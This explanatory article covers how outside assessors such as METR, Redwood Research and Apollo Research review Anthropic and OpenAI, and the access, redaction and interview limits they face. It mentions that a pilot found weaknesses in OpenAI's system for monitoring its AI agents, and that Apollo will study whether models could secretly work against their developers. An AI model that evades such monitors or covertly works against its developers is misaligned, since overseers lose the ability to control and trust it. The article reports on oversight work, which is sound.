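METR has shown in a separate project that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold. METR also found that the public Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration",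 according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

In the same project, redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but commercial sensitivity would also be a reason to withhold a great deal of embarrassing information.

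Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks have far more of them, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reported. How much this matters depends on the problem. If assessors could read a random tenth of a company's documents, they would have a 10% chance of finding a problem that appears in only one. If it appeared in 20 documents, the chance of finding it would be

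1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A small team can therefore discover a widespread bad habit but will probably miss a single ignored warning, unless an employee points it out.

Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that AI companies select their assessors, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR accepts no payment for its work, but companies give it access to models and free use of them, which they could withdraw. Anthropic's policy requires the Trust to approve the external reviewers of Risk Reports, which takes some of the choice away from executives.

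### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI first tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had.

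On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms.

| | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may interview |
| **METR** | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | One training run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
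| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The rules on redactions have improved since the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement or Apollo has independent evidence for it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers would then know there was a dispute but might not learn what it was about.

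The rules on interviews are more worrying. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This comes from HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of a story by the American broadcaster NPR.

An invented example shows how much this could matter even if the company has nothing to hide. Five of 500 employees know about a serious problem, and OpenAI picks 20 people for interviews at random. The chance that the assessors meet at least one of the five is only about 19%. If employees could approach the assessors privately, and each of the five had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one came forward would be

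1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Employees may decide not to start the conversation if they know the company will hear about it. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety project. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious.

Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scope was very narrow and that none of them could read employees' Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they investigated. thezvi welcomed the projects but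 pointed out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. The company had described the agreements as a first phase and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

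The lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had offered a month earlier, when there were no standards either. METR now works with both companies, so outsiders can compare how the same assessor fares under different terms. But if METR reports more problems at Anthropic, that may be because Anthropic let it see more.
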